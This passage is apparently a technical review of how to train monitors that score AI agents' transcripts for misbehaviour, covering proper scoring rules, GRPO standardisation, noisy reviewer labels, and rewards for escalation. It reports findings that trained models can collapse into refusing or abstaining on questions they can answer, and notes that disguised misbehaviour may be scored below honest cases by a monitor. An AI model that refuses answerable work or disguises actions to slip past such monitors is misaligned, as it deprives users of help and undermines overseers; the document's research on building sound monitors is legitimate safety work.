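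| Reward | With standardisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log-loss | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 on the same benchmark, so training with standardisation made it worse. About half of the gap in the Brier row comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible loss. The standardised run produced 121 of them in 3,188 forecasts, against 3 in the other run. In the log-loss row, the counts were similar, at 10 and 13. Among usable forecasts, accuracy didn't differ significantly between runs for either reward, and standardisation mostly harmed calibration by making the model overconfident.

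Removing the division requires no extra computation. Both papers prove that the remaining step, subtracting the group's average, shrinks the average update slightly but doesn't change its direction. A developer who trains a monitor's suspicion score with GRPO should therefore switch off the division.

### Does the score need reinforcement learning at all?

Reinforcement learning suits problems where a program can grade an output but can't compute how to improve it. A developer with labelled transcripts has a better option if the monitor's suspicion score is the probability of the decision token "misbehaviour" or the output of a small added layer. Brier and log-loss are then differentiable functions of the monitor's weights, so supervised training can minimise them directly, without sampling outputs or grouping them.

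*Narrow Decision Models* makes this case through a reward that several recent decision models use. The model samples an answer from its own probabilities and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that answer. For a deletion with a suspicion score of 0.30, the rewards are:

| Sampled verdict | Deletion was misbehaviour | Deletion was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Misbehaviour" | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0 − 0.30 = −0.30 |
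| "Benign" | 0 − 0.70 = −0.70 | 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 |

The right verdict leads by 1.4 when the deletion was misbehaviour and by 0.6 when it was harmless. Over a hundred deletions, the upward push on the score from the thirty cases of misbehaviour (30 × 1.4) and the downward push from the seventy harmless ones (70 × 0.6) both total 42, so the score stays at 0.30.

The balance is no accident. In the average update, an answer a contributes its probability p(a), times its reward, times the slope of ln p(a). The slope of the logarithm is the slope of p(a) divided by p(a), so the probability cancels. What remains is the reward, c(a) − p(a), times the slope of p(a), where c(a) is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Summed over the answers, this is half the gradient of the squared errors, with the sign that reduces them. Sampling therefore gives a noisy estimate of half the Brier gradient, which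 the developer could have computed exactly. (With two verdicts, both squared errors equal (s − y)², so half their sum is the Brier loss used here so far.)

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) reports a run that used the Brier score itself as the reward for sampled answers. Accuracy on SST-5, which has five levels of sentiment, fell from 63.6% to 11.1%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Rewards of "correct" and "correct minus stated probability" both avoided the collapse. Accuracy probably collapsed for the reason already seen in question answering, where a wrong answer with a low stated confidence loses almost no reward.

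### What the comparisons found

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained the same model both ways. SanSi has 1.4 billion parameters and gives a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The direct version minimised log-loss plus Brier throughout. The other version did so for the first 200 of 1,000 steps, then sampled 32 answers at a time and used the reward "correct minus stated probability". The results are averages over three runs of each version, on 10,027 test questions:

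| Measure | Direct loss | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| AUROC for missing evidence | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Confident answers to unanswerable questions | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The AUROC row measures how well the model's confidence separates questions that include the key evidence from questions that lack it. This is close to what a monitor needs when a transcript omits the tool results. Reinforcement learning produced better overall calibration in all three runs but worse detection of missing evidence.

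The lower ECE is weak evidence for reinforcement learning, because the two versions also optimised different objectives. After the first 200 steps, the sampled reward used only the Brier score, while the direct loss kept its log-loss term. When Gan and colleagues dropped the Brier score from the direct loss, ECE rose to 0.104, so the balance between the two scores affects calibration. A direct loss with only the Brier score would have made a fairer comparison.

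Group standardisation was left out because, with two possible answers, dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation would stop them from depending on how far the stated probability was from the outcome.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports a conflicting result on calibration. Training with sampled answers gave a similar overall decision score to training with exact gradients but didn't improve calibration. The paper's exact method also isn't a pure proper score, because it adds terms for useful decisions and for getting several related questions right together. Neither comparison involved monitors or long transcripts.

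Training directly on a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibrated scores. *Narrow Decision Models* trained a model on log-loss plus a quadratic score such as Brier. On multiple-choice questions from fresh synthetic data, the model's average confidence was 86.5%, but its accuracy was 67.8%. Rescaling its confidence using held-out examples cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.188 to 0.033. On yes-or-no questions, the form closest to a monitor's, the ECE was already 0.012, and rescaling raised it to 0.030. A proper loss rewards calibration on the training examples, and a model that fits those examples too closely can still be overconfident on new ones.

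### What reinforcement learning still offers

A direct loss can't easily train the reasoning a monitor writes before its score. The monitor's expected loss is the loss of its score, averaged over all the reasoning it might write first. Training can lower this average by improving the score that follows a given piece of reasoning, which a direct loss does exactly. It can also make reasoning that leads to good scores more common, but that requires sampling several pieces of reasoning and rewarding the better ones.

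A developer can combine the two, training the reasoning with a proper reward and the score with a direct proper loss. Yaldiz and colleagues' repair for moderation models had this structure, and using the true label as the target would remove its bias. The direct loss also helps when the monitor almost never samples a moderate score, because it can change that score's probability without a sample. The developer should leave standardisation off for the reasoning as well, because it would favour arguments that lead to extreme scores.

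Reinforcement learning can also teach a monitor what to investigate. Ye and colleagues separated this skill from forecasting by giving different models the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found. The trained agent's articles lowered every model's Brier loss, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models had the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's, and without articles it was 0.035 lower. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and a direct loss might have taught some of that skill too. A monitor that can open files or query logs might gain more from learning where to look, but a forecasting result can't show whether it would.

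A third use is learning from partial feedback. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of sending a legal document to one office. The result shows whether that office was correct, but if it wasn't, the result doesn't show which office was. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) trains with a direct loss where it has labels and a sampled Brier reward where it sees only the outcome of an action. Partial feedback matters little for a monitor with two verdicts, because knowing that "benign" was wrong reveals the label. It matters more if the monitor must name one of ten kinds of misbehaviour and the reviewer confirms or rejects only that one.

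### Extra terms that move the best score

Developers usually combine a proper score with penalties for malformed answers and bonuses for other qualities. Some of these additions change which suspicion score gets the highest reward.

A format penalty is safe if the monitor can avoid it completely while still giving its best score. Ye and colleagues prove that such a penalty doesn't change the best forecasts, although it may change the path of training. A rule that accepts only multiples of 0.1 fails this condition, because a monitor could no longer write 0.02 for a routine edit.

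To keep log-loss finite, a program may raise the probability given to the true label to a minimum value whenever it is lower. Ye and colleagues show that this rule isn't proper, so it can reward overconfident scores. With a minimum of 0.01, a monitor that scores the routine edits 0 has an expected loss of 0.092, lower than the 0.098 it would get for the honest score of 0.02. With that minimum, 0 is the best score for any transcript with less than about a 2.7% chance of misbehaviour. Clipping the score itself, as described earlier, avoids this because a score of 0 then also incurs a small loss on harmless transcripts.

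Ranking bonuses have a larger effect. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of k times the gap between the scores of a guilty and a harmless transcript, and trains on equal numbers of both. Each guilty transcript then earns an extra ks and each harmless one loses ks. The expected reward, leaving out a constant, is

−(s − p)² + k(2p − 1)s,

which is highest at s = p + k(2p − 1)/2, or at the nearest end of the scale if that falls outside it. For the three kinds of transcript, the best scores are:

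| Transcript | True probability | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unexplained deletion | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Token upload | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bonus is designed to make the monitor overconfident, and it can damage the ranking it was meant to improve. With k = 0.2, every transcript with less than about an 8% chance of misbehaviour gets a score of 0, so a reviewer can't tell a 7% case from a 0.1% case. With a proper score weighted towards the relevant cut-offs, the monitor still does best by reporting its honest estimate.

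## What should the label be when a transcript is ambiguous?

A monitor's honest estimate is a forecast of the label. If reviewers label transcripts carelessly or by different standards, a proper score trains the monitor to predict those errors and inconsistencies too. The meaning of a suspicion score of 0.30 therefore depends on how the transcripts were labeled.

### Why a label can be uncertain

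Suppose an agent deletes a file partway through its task. The transcript may lack the deciding evidence, such as whether the user still needed the file. Reviewers may also know all the facts but disagree about whether unrequested tidying counts as misbehaviour. Or the label may be wrong because a reviewer misread the command. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) makes part of this distinction by separating the uncertainty that remains with clean labels from errors that the labelling process adds.

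A second round of labelling can separate real disagreement from mistakes, which votes alone can't do. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset, VariErr, built this way. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. Labels that annotators reject on a second look are probably mistakes, and any disagreement left among the accepted labels reflects a real difference in judgment.

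### What a proper score teaches

When evidence is missing, a proper score trains the monitor to report how often similar transcripts turn out to be misbehaviour, which is 0.30 for the deletions. This works only if the labeller has information the monitor lacks, as in RLCR's questions with evidence removed, where the labelling program still had the right answers. Reviewers who see only the transcript and pick the more likely verdict will label every deletion benign, and the monitor will learn to score them 0. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because they all lack the same evidence.

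When reviewers disagree about a transcript, the developer can use one randomly chosen reviewer's verdict as the label, or collect many votes and use the share who would flag it. Both methods train the monitor to report that share. Call the share r and the monitor's score s. A single reviewer's label is 1 with probability r, so the expected Brier loss is lowest at s = r. With r as a fractional label, the loss is (s − r)², which is also lowest at s = r.

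*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the same equivalence for log-loss and tests it on 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled. Training on the majority label gave an ECE of 0.070. Fractional labels gave 0.0185, and drawing one person's vote at random for each pass through the data gave 0.0186. Keeping the same draw for 50 passes raised log-loss from 0.50 to 0.67, probably because the model memorized individual votes. A developer with several votes on each of a few thousand transcripts should therefore draw a new vote for each transcript on every pass.

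The closest experiment to training a monitor this way is in *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). The models read two answers to a prompt and stated the probability that a reviewer would prefer the second. One language model played all the reviewers, using randomly chosen personas, so the disagreement was simulated. One version of each model was trained using GRPO with a Brier reward on 50,000 pairs with one label each. Another was trained with supervised learning on 5,000 pairs, each with the average of ten labels. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the true share of reviewers who preferred the second answer was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with averages. ECE was 0.088 and 0.097, respectively.

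This shows that a model can learn a share of reviewers without ever seeing a fraction. It doesn't show that single labels are better than fractions, because the model with single labels saw ten times as many pairs, and the supervised version learned to copy a number as text, not to minimize a proper loss.

Fractional labels also limit the damage from GRPO's group standardisation. When a group's scores are close together, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards preserves the direction of each update but not its size, so the monitor's score settles at the median label of similar transcripts instead of the mean. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of flagging a deletion, the mean label is 0.30, but the median is 0 with one reviewer per transcript, 0.20 with five and 0.30 with ten. Turning off the division is still simpler than hiring ten reviewers.

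### Wrong labels

Suppose reviewers mislabel a share e of transcripts, equally often in both directions. A transcript then has the label "misbehaviour" if it is misbehaviour and the reviewer is right, or if it is benign and the reviewer is wrong. A proper score teaches the monitor the total probability:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives a formula for how labelling errors change the probability that a monitor learns. Suppose a routine edit has a 0.02 probability of being misbehaviour, and 5% of labels are wrong. The monitor then scores the edit 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068, more than three times the true probability. Out of a thousand routine edits, about 68 are labelled "misbehaviour", and 49 of those labels are wrong.

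Errors in one direction may be more common in practice, because reviewers can miss misbehaviour and label the transcript benign. If they detect a share d of it and never raise a false alarm, the monitor learns the score d × p, a relation that *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives. The table compares the two kinds of error:

| Transcript | True probability | 5% errors both ways | 60% of misbehaviour detected |
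|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 0.02 | 0.068 | 0.012 |
| Unexplained deletion | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Token upload | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.57 |

If the training labels missed some misbehaviour, a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.2 would no longer flag deletions. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives the general formula for labels that contain both kinds of error at different rates. If a is the chance that a benign transcript is labelled "misbehaviour" and b is the chance that misbehaviour is labelled "benign", the monitor learns to report a + (1 − a − b)p, where p is the true probability of misbehaviour.

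These errors preserve the ranking if they are equally common for every kind of transcript, and a developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) divides the score by the detection rate, so 0.18 becomes 0.18/0.6 = 0.30. If the rate is unknown, more than one corrected score fits the labels, because a missing "misbehaviour" label may mean either that misbehaviour is unlikely or that reviewers rarely notice it.

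Unequal detection rates can also reverse the ranking. If reviewers detect 90% of guilty deletions but only 25% of uploads that an agent has disguised, the monitor scores the deletions 0.27 and the uploads 0.24. Developers could estimate the detection rates by planting misbehaviour among the transcripts they send for review, although this only covers the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to plant.

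A similar bias arises when a monitor's output determines which cases people review. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) looks for safe runs among a monitor's alarms, using runs that the monitor confidently accepted as examples of safe behaviour. The paper warns that these examples may not resemble the safe runs that the monitor wrongly flagged. Training labels can be biased in the same way. If reviewers check only the alarms and everything else is labelled benign, a new monitor trained on those labels learns to accept the unsafe runs that the old one missed.

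### How often reviewers agree

In most published checks, people agree in 80% to 97% of cases on whether an agent misbehaved. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 runs in *LPS-Bench* (2026) and on 128 of 160 in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026). In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators all agreed on the safety of 70 of 84 actions.

Annotators agree less when they must judge more than whether something went wrong. For *hacktrace* (2026), an annotator checked 305 coding runs and agreed with the dataset's labels 97.0% of the time on whether the agent had taken a shortcut, but 78.5% of the time on which kind. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators matched the official label for how the agent failed in only 60% to 72% of unsafe runs. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 98.6% of tool-misuse flags but gave the same helpfulness rating only 49.6% of the time.

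Small differences in annotator agreement matter for a monitor's lowest scores. If all disagreement came from independent mistakes, equally common in both directions, 97% agreement would mean that each annotator is wrong about 1.5% of the time, and 80% agreement would mean about 11%. A monitor trained on one label per transcript would then score a routine edit 0.03 at 97% agreement and 0.13 at 80%.

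Agreement on everyday transcripts is probably lower than these figures suggest, because benchmark builders write scenarios with definite rules and often remove unclear cases. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples, four because the scenario had no clear user request and four because annotators could defend more than one label. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of misbehaviour monitors, uses binary labels to reduce ambiguity, but notes that real monitoring may not be binary.

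Combining datasets adds another source of disagreement because their labels can follow different definitions. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) merged eleven public datasets on reward hacking, where a model satisfies a test without doing the intended task. Human reviewers had checked some labels, while a language model or a fixed rule had checked others. The paper recorded which method applied to each case, so a developer could estimate the error rate for each method.

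People disagree far more about harmful content. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. All five annotators chose the same severity for only 4.1% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.32 over the full set of comments, including harmless ones, compared with 0.74 in *AURA-Eval*. Part of the difference may be because the comment annotators had to grade severity on a four-level scale.

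### Four ways to label a disputed case

Suppose five reviewers examine each deletion, and each has a 30% chance of flagging it because reviewers disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. The developer could use the majority label or a fractional label. When fewer than four reviewers agree, the developer could instead label the case "unclear" or drop it. The table shows what each choice teaches the monitor. For fractional labels, the binary reward is the share of reviewers who agree with the verdict.

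| Treatment | Brier reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.16 | "Benign" |
| Fractional label | 0.30 | "Benign" |
| Third label | 0.53 benign, 0.44 unclear, 0.03 misbehaviour | "Benign" |
| Dropping the case | 0.06 | "Benign" |

The majority label makes the monitor too confident, because a majority of the five reviewers flags a deletion only 16% of the time. Dropping disputed cases is worse, because it removes 44% of the deletions and nearly all the rest are labeled "benign". The monitor will still encounter disputed deletions in use, but it will score them 0.06.

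Under a binary reward, the choice makes no difference for the deletions, but it matters for more evenly disputed cases. If between about a third and two thirds of reviewers would flag a transcript, "unclear" is the most common of the three labels, so the monitor learns to answer "unclear". With that answer, the monitor predicts that reviewers will be split, but not which way most of them lean. Answering "unclear" also differs from escalating, which needs a reward that accounts for the cost of a review.

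If reviewers disagree because some of them made mistakes, majority labels work better than fractional ones. When three reviewers each make errors 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the monitor learns to give a routine edit a score of 0.027. With fractional labels, which keep the errors, it would learn to give 0.068. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) used majority vote to settle its annotators' disagreements about agents' actions. This is reasonable if most of the disagreements came from mistakes, but it hides any real disagreement about the rules. When the transcript lacks the deciding evidence, the developer has to find out what happened, for example by asking the user.

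### Do fractional labels improve calibration?

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared majority and fractional labels on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Measured against the share of people who chose each answer, fractional labels cut the Brier loss from 0.118 to 0.079 and the ECE from 0.090 to 0.031. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

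But the ordinary ECE, which treats the majority label as the truth, rose from 0.036 to 0.098. If 30% of reviewers would flag a deletion, a monitor that gives it a score of 0.30 looks badly calibrated when the test label is always "benign". Developers who train on fractional labels therefore need to test on them too.

Kohli also varied the number of annotators. Three annotators per item gave 81% of the improvement in matching the shares, but only 51% of the improvement in identifying which items people dispute. With 20, the figures were 94% and 89%. On conversations that people had rated safe or unsafe, which is closer to monitoring, three annotators gave 90% and 62%.

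Correcting a trained model's confidence may provide most of the benefit of retraining it on fractional labels. When Bisharat and colleagues trained a severity classifier on majority labels, its Brier loss against the annotators' vote shares was 0.294. Rescaling its confidence with one parameter, fitted to majority labels, lowered the loss to 0.182, and a 12-parameter correction fitted to fractional labels lowered it to 0.144. Retraining on fractional labels and then applying the same correction lowered it to 0.137. They estimate that even a perfect model would score 0.069, because five votes are a small sample. The correction worked almost as well with one vote per comment (0.146), so a team with a trained monitor could try it before paying for more reviews. But on two other datasets, the 12-parameter correction did no better than one-parameter rescaling.

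Fractional labels don't reliably make verdicts more accurate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found no significant gain in accuracy from them on disputed social media posts. However, the model's average confidence in its mistakes about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive fell from 0.710 to 0.648.

Researchers have also held three public competitions on learning with disagreements (LeWiDi), in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Leonardelli and colleagues report that 15 teams entered the latest one, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and relations between sentences. The three best systems predicted each annotator's answer, then calculated the share of annotators giving each answer. On irony, the best average distance from the true shares was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for always giving the most common distribution. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in training,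 so the competition didn't test how well such systems would predict a new reviewer's answers.

The competition's distance measure for irony adds up absolute differences, which suits an evaluation where the shares are known. Rewarding a monitor by the absolute difference between its score and a single label per transcript would push its scores to 0 or 1, as shown earlier.

A calibrated score still doesn't show which cases people would dispute. In the cyberbullying study, the model's uncertainty identified disputed comments with an AUROC of only 0.54. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic, found that models trained on fractional labels beat a word-count baseline at identifying disputed cases by only 0.01 to 0.08.

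In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 set-ups on three tasks and found that reasoning trained with right-or-wrong rewards made models worse at predicting disagreement. Such training may have the same effect on monitors. A monitor could instead report two numbers for a deletion: the probability that the user didn't want it, and the share of reviewers who would call an unwanted deletion misbehaviour. A developer could then train each number with its own labels and proper scoring rule.

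## How should a monitor be rewarded for passing a case on?

Once a monitor has a suspicion score, it can pass the transcript as benign, flag it as misbehaviour or escalate it to a reviewer. The best choice depends on how much harm a miss would do, how much harm a false alarm would do and how much effort a review takes, so a reward for escalation has to reflect all three.

### When a review is worth its cost

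Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, and the reviewer always reaches the right verdict. If p is the probability of misbehaviour, passing the transcript costs 10p on average and flagging it costs 1 − p. A review is cheaper than passing when p is above 0.05, and cheaper than flagging when p is below 0.5. The table shows the expected cost of each choice:

| Transcript | p | Pass | Flag | Review |
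|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Unexplained deletion | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Token upload | 0.95 | 9.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The monitor should therefore escalate only the deletions. For a hundred transcripts of each kind, the total penalty is then 75. If the monitor couldn't escalate, its best policy would be to flag every deletion, and the total would be 95.

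In general, if the losses are M for a miss, F for a false alarm and R for a review, escalating has the lowest expected loss when p is between R/M and 1 − R/F. This range shrinks as R increases. If R is 0.8, the range is 0.08 to 0.2, and the monitor should flag the deletions. If R is above MF/(M + F), about 0.91 here, the range is empty and the monitor should never escalate.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss 10% of the misbehaviour that reaches them, the expected loss from reviewing a deletion is 0.5 + 10 × 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.80, and the expected loss from flagging it is now lower. Like labelling, escalation helps only if the reviewer knows something the monitor doesn't. A reviewer who sees only the transcript and calls every deletion benign raises the expected loss to 3.5, which is worse than passing the deletion without a review.

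### The usual reward rarely suits a monitor

Most experiments on abstention use a simpler reward from question answering: 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability a of being right, it earns a − L(1 − a) on average, so answering earns more than abstaining when a is above L/(1 + L). Che and colleagues call this value Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

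TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method for reducing false answers, sets L to 1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives that the model should then abstain when its chance of being right is below one half. This threshold makes sense for open questions, where even the best guess may have only a 10% chance of being right.

A monitor chooses between two verdicts, and the better one is right at least half the time. With L = 1, abstaining therefore never earns more than the better verdict. For a deletion, "benign" earns 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, while abstaining earns 0. A larger penalty changes this:

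| L | Chance of being right needed to give a verdict | Values of p where abstaining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

With L = 4, the monitor escalates the deletions, which is correct under the costs above. But it escalates over a range of p that is symmetrical around 0.5, while the range based on the costs is 0.05 to 0.5. As a result, the monitor learns to answer "benign" at p = 0.10, where it should escalate, and to escalate at p = 0.70, where it should flag. Raising L to 19 would fix the decision at 0.10 but make the monitor escalate almost every case with p below 0.95. A better reward uses the costs directly: −10 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm, −0.5 for escalating and 0 for a right verdict.

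Some experiments vary the reward for abstaining and keep the penalty for a wrong answer, L, fixed. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that a reward of ρ for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty of (L + ρ)/(1 − ρ) with no reward for abstaining. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the effective penalty is 3, so a monitor would do best to abstain when p is between 0.25 and 0.75.

### How training can end in silence

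Chow's threshold describes the best behaviour under the reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that under some conditions a model drifts towards refusing every question, including those it can answer.

Suppose the model first decides whether to answer, and answers with probability π. The average update to that decision is proportional to π(1 − π) times the expected gain from answering. A model that rarely answers therefore learns slowly to answer more, because it seldom receives the rewards for answering. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000.

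Developers usually add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its behaviour before training. Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so it fades along with the reward signal. (A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would keep pulling, but standard training doesn't use it.)

The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
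- The decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, through a signal with a limited range. Pressure to stay silent on hard questions then spreads to easy ones.
- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyse. As the model learns to abstain, its average reward rises towards zero, because abstaining earns more than giving answers that lose reward on average. A developer watching the training curve would therefore see what looks like progress.

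Che and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

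A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then rose to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The recovery was partial, since the average probability was only 0.65.

The researchers built the training mixes so that answering everything would lose reward, and the model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. A monitor that reasons before deciding could behave differently.

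*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a related pattern on grade-school mathematics. The untrained model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34 per wrong answer. With penalties between 25% and 80% of that, the trained model answered at least 97% of problems, including most of those too hard to be worth attempting. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. Whether it abstained depended heavily on the average difficulty of the whole set, when it should have depended on the difficulty of each problem.

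Whether a monitor would collapse into escalating everything depends partly on its training mix. Before reinforcement learning, the StepGuard monitor was right on 69.3% of safe cases and 91.1% of unsafe ones. Under the penalties above, a monitor with those error rates that decided every case itself would average a penalty of (0.307 × 1 + 0.089 × 10)/2 = 0.60 per transcript on an even mix. Escalating every case would average only 0.50, so training could push the monitor to do that. If 2% of the training transcripts were misbehaviour, deciding every case would average 0.32, and this pressure would disappear. A balanced training set gives the monitor more examples of misbehaviour to learn from, but it also makes collapse more likely.

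A monitor that improves quickly might avoid learning to pass cases on instead of judging them. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* models training as a race between learning to solve problems and learning not to attempt them. A model that starts further below the break-even accuracy has to attempt more problems or learn faster if it is to learn to solve them before it stops attempting them. This suggests rewarding a monitor for escalation only after it has learned to judge transcripts well.

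### Standardisation erases the penalty

Group standardisation causes a different problem. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains one answer and seven abstentions. After standardisation, the answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty L. Che and colleagues conclude that when answers are rare, standardisation turns every penalty into a penalty of 1 and moves the threshold for answering to a 50% chance of being right. With L = 4.5, the model then learns to answer when its chance of being right is between 50% and 82%, even though the reward was meant to make it abstain.

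A penalty of 1 never makes abstention pay on a two-way verdict. For a monitor, the penalty can also vanish when answers are common. All eight judgments of a transcript share one label, so if the monitor's verdicts agree with one another, they are all right or all wrong. Suppose four judgments of each deletion are "benign" and four are abstentions, with L = 4. The table shows how far "benign" leads abstention:

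| | Each of 70 harmless deletions | Each of 30 guilty deletions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before standardisation | 1 | −4 | −50 |
| After standardisation | 2 | −2 | 80 |

The original rewards favour abstention, but the standardised ones favour "benign". The standardised total would still be 80 if L were 40 or 400.

Setting separate penalties for misses and false alarms doesn't solve this. Before standardisation, the rewards in a group split between "benign" and escalation strongly favour escalation, because a miss carries a penalty of 10. After standardisation, the seventy harmless deletions outweigh the thirty guilty ones, and the monitor learns to pass the deletions as benign, which has the highest average penalty of the three choices. Groups that also contain "misbehaviour" keep some information about the penalties, but not enough. If the three answers are equally common, "benign"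 still gets the largest total push. These results follow from the formula, and a training run could differ.

Switching off standardisation preserves the penalties but doesn't prevent the collapse into silence. Che and colleagues' language models still collapsed when trained with RLOO, which doesn't standardise.

### Small changes in the reward, large changes in behaviour

If training followed Chow's threshold, a developer could adjust the abstention rate smoothly by changing the reward for abstaining. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B with TruthRL. The reward was −1 for a wrong answer and between −1 and 0 for abstaining.

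When abstaining earned −1, no more than a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage fell abruptly, although the models should have abstained only when their chance of being right was below 5%. Raising the reward to 0 had little further effect, even though it moves that threshold to 50%. In the main experiments, with three models and three datasets, coverage varied by at most five percentage points across rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations.

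Standardisation is a likely cause, because in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining gets the same boost whether its reward is −0.9 or 0.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a jump in one model and a gradual rise in another. They trained both on medical questions with four options and an added "I don't know":

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen3-4B abstains |
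|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite was right on 46.8% of questions and Qwen on 67.5%. For Granite, answering everything becomes worse than abstaining when the reward for abstaining is somewhere between −0.25 and 0, which is where its abstention rate jumps. For Qwen, answering everything is still slightly better at a reward of 0.3. This fits the theory of Che and colleagues, although the test set had only about 100 questions.

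### Two repairs for TruthRL

*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) describes an "abstention trap" in TruthRL's reward. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, and these groups make abstention more likely. In the run with the smallest batch size, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. All rewards in a group were then equal, so learning stopped. The untrained model was right on only 38.7% of these questions, so answering every question would also have lost reward on average.

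KARL bases the reward for abstaining on the group of answers sampled for the same question. If at least one is right, KARL treats the question as answerable by the model, and abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns 1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

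On the Natural Questions dataset, the KARL model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for TruthRL. KARL's main gain came from answering more questions (59% against 46%), though a slightly smaller share of its answers were right (72% against 75%).

In TIAR, Pan and colleagues keep TruthRL's reward and standardisation but adjust the advantage of abstaining. If a share c of the attempted answers in a group are right, TIAR adds 1 − 2c to that advantage, which raises it by 1 when every attempt is wrong and lowers it by 1 when every attempt is right. They make the adjustment after standardisation because changing the reward weakened the signal from rare right answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points. TIAR beat TruthRL on only 17 of 31 test datasets on a combined measure of precision and recall for abstention, and each result comes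 from a single training run.

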